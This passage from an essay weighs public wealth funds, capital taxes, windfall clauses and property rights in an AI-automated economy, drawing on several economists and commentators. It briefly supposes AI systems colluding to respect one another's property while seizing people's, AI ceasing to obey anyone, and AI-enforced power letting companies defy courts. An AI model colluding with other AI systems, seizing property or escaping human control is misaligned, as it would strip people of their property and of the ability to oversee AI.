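The fund could keep its half by reinvesting everything, but citizens would get nothing for 50 years, and many would die before the first payment. The fund would also have to earn as much as private owners. If it earned 8 percent because it couldn't buy into the best private companies, its share would fall to 29 percent.

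The tax works better for people who need money now. If the fund pays out a fraction *d* of its value each year, and receives a smaller fraction *t* of private wealth, its part of all capital eventually settles at

*t* / *d*,

provided the owners reinvest everything else. With a payout of 5 percent and a tax of 2 percent, the fund moves toward 40 percent, whatever return capital earns. The 5 percent payout is the most that Congress could spend under Sanders's bill, and 2.5 percent is the rate of Altman's proposed levy. Together they would keep a fund at half indefinitely.

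With 2 percent going into the fund, the tax makes the fund about three times as large after 50 years as it would otherwise be, but it also leaves the economy with about 36 percent less capital, because more of the returns go to people who spend them. Trammell and Patel expect this loss of capital to be a worse problem in an automated economy, where growth would depend on how much people save.

The example exaggerates how thrifty owners are, since real owners buy houses, give to charity and divide their money among children. If they spent half of their returns too, the fund would keep its half without any tax. However, Trammell and Patel's argument applies even if only some owners are thrifty, because people who persistently save more than everyone else eventually own nearly everything.

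### What the critics dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or extra capital would have to stay profitable however much of it there was. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. To give an investor a 5 percent return, a $100 machine that loses 10 percent of its value annually must earn $15 a year. If it loses 30 percent, as Trammell and Patel report for AI chips, it must earn $35.

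If investment stopped at that point, capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 percent and stay there. A general strike would still cut output by at least 30 percent, so workers would keep a good deal of leverage. Albrecht warns that in such an economy a tax on capital would hurt workers, because companies would invest less and wages would fall. He takes property rights for granted because he is writing about an economy that still works much like today's.

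In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he lists several that they left unstated: people survive, people rather than AI systems own most capital, and everyone respects property claims forever, even claims to whole galaxies. He finds it implausible that all of these would hold. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. They might also agree among themselves to respect one another's property and take everyone else's.

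Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that people have good reason to fear large fortunes, because wealth can buy political power. If voters kept control, he expects they would redistribute a great deal, and a very small tax could support everyone.

Mowshowitz endorses a criticism from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's share of capital and their capacity for useful violence to fall toward zero together, so that people would also lose control of the state. A comment below Trammell and Patel's essay makes the same case and adds that a biological weapon would threaten people far more than it would threaten a state that ran on machines. If threatening the state with such weapons did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people around.

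A forum post, *On Owning Galaxies*, goes further and argues that property rights would not survive superintelligence, because they are entries in government databases that hold only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it.

Alexander answered in the comments that property might survive if AI keeps following its developers' written rules. Those rules require it to obey the law, and a chief executive who wanted to change them secretly would have to get past employees, shareholders and the government. He added that the people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich and fond of the existing order, and nobody would have much time to design another. Other commenters replied that today's models don't follow their rules reliably.

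If AI stopped obeying anyone, a billionaire's shares and a citizen's dividend would be equally worthless. That possibility is a strong reason to work on AI safety, but not a reason to prefer one way of sharing wealth to another.

### Could a company overpower the courts?

A windfall clause would face this problem in an acute form, because the company would owe the most money just when it had become hardest to control. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with large obligations would "by definition, be one of the most powerful agents in the world". Besides looking for loopholes, as Leike feared, it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses, lawmakers or the police. They propose five safeguards:

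- choosing courts whose orders reach many countries
- choosing courts that are stable and good at enforcing their decisions
- giving the distributor shares in the company
- making the company pay the distributor's legal fees
- giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court

The AI safeguard would matter most if AI systems had become much better lawyers than people. But the company would have to hand over the model while trying to win its case against the distributor, and the distributor would be relying on a lawyer that its opponent had built. The contract could instead require the company to give an independent body a copy of each new model before any dispute began.

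Shares might also help. A company could refuse to make a donation and still pay its investors, but it would find it harder to cheat a distributor whose shares had to receive the same dividend as everyone else's.

All five safeguards assume that someone will carry out a court's orders. Police officers and officials do this now, and they can refuse to work for a company that defies the law. If AI did their jobs, enforcement would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their contract can't solve this and call the survival of the rule of law a much broader problem.

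They also expect governments would find it much harder to introduce a new tax after a windfall. Like Huang and Manning's argument about timing, this is a good reason to write the obligation early, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could enforce it later.

### Who would secure property protect?

Strong property rights could be the best protection for people with small claims. A founder might be able to defend a fortune with lobbyists or private robots, but a retired nurse with $10,000 in an index fund depends entirely on the law. If governments or companies began to take property, they would probably start with people who couldn't fight back. If her shares grew by 10 percent a year for 50 years, she or her heirs would have about $1.2 million, even if nobody needed their work.

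Over the same period, a founder's $10 billion would grow to about $1.2 trillion, still a million times as much. Someone who began with nothing would still have nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Secure property rights would do little for them unless they first received some property, and rules that stopped governments from taxing large fortunes would make it harder to provide any.

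Securing ownership therefore helps most after a country has spread it widely. Securing it earlier mainly preserves the lead of people who invested early in AI. Bostrom's proposed promise against confiscatory taxes has this weakness because it would protect a founder's trillions as firmly as a small investor's savings.

A constitution could forbid the government to sell or seize citizens' equal shares in a public fund and still allow it to tax fortunes above some very high level. Trammell and Patel think voters could accept heavy taxes on inherited capital without weakening personal rights in general, because most people already see a difference between inheriting money and earning it. But a constitution needs people who can enforce it, so citizens would have to win these protections while governments and companies still needed their work.
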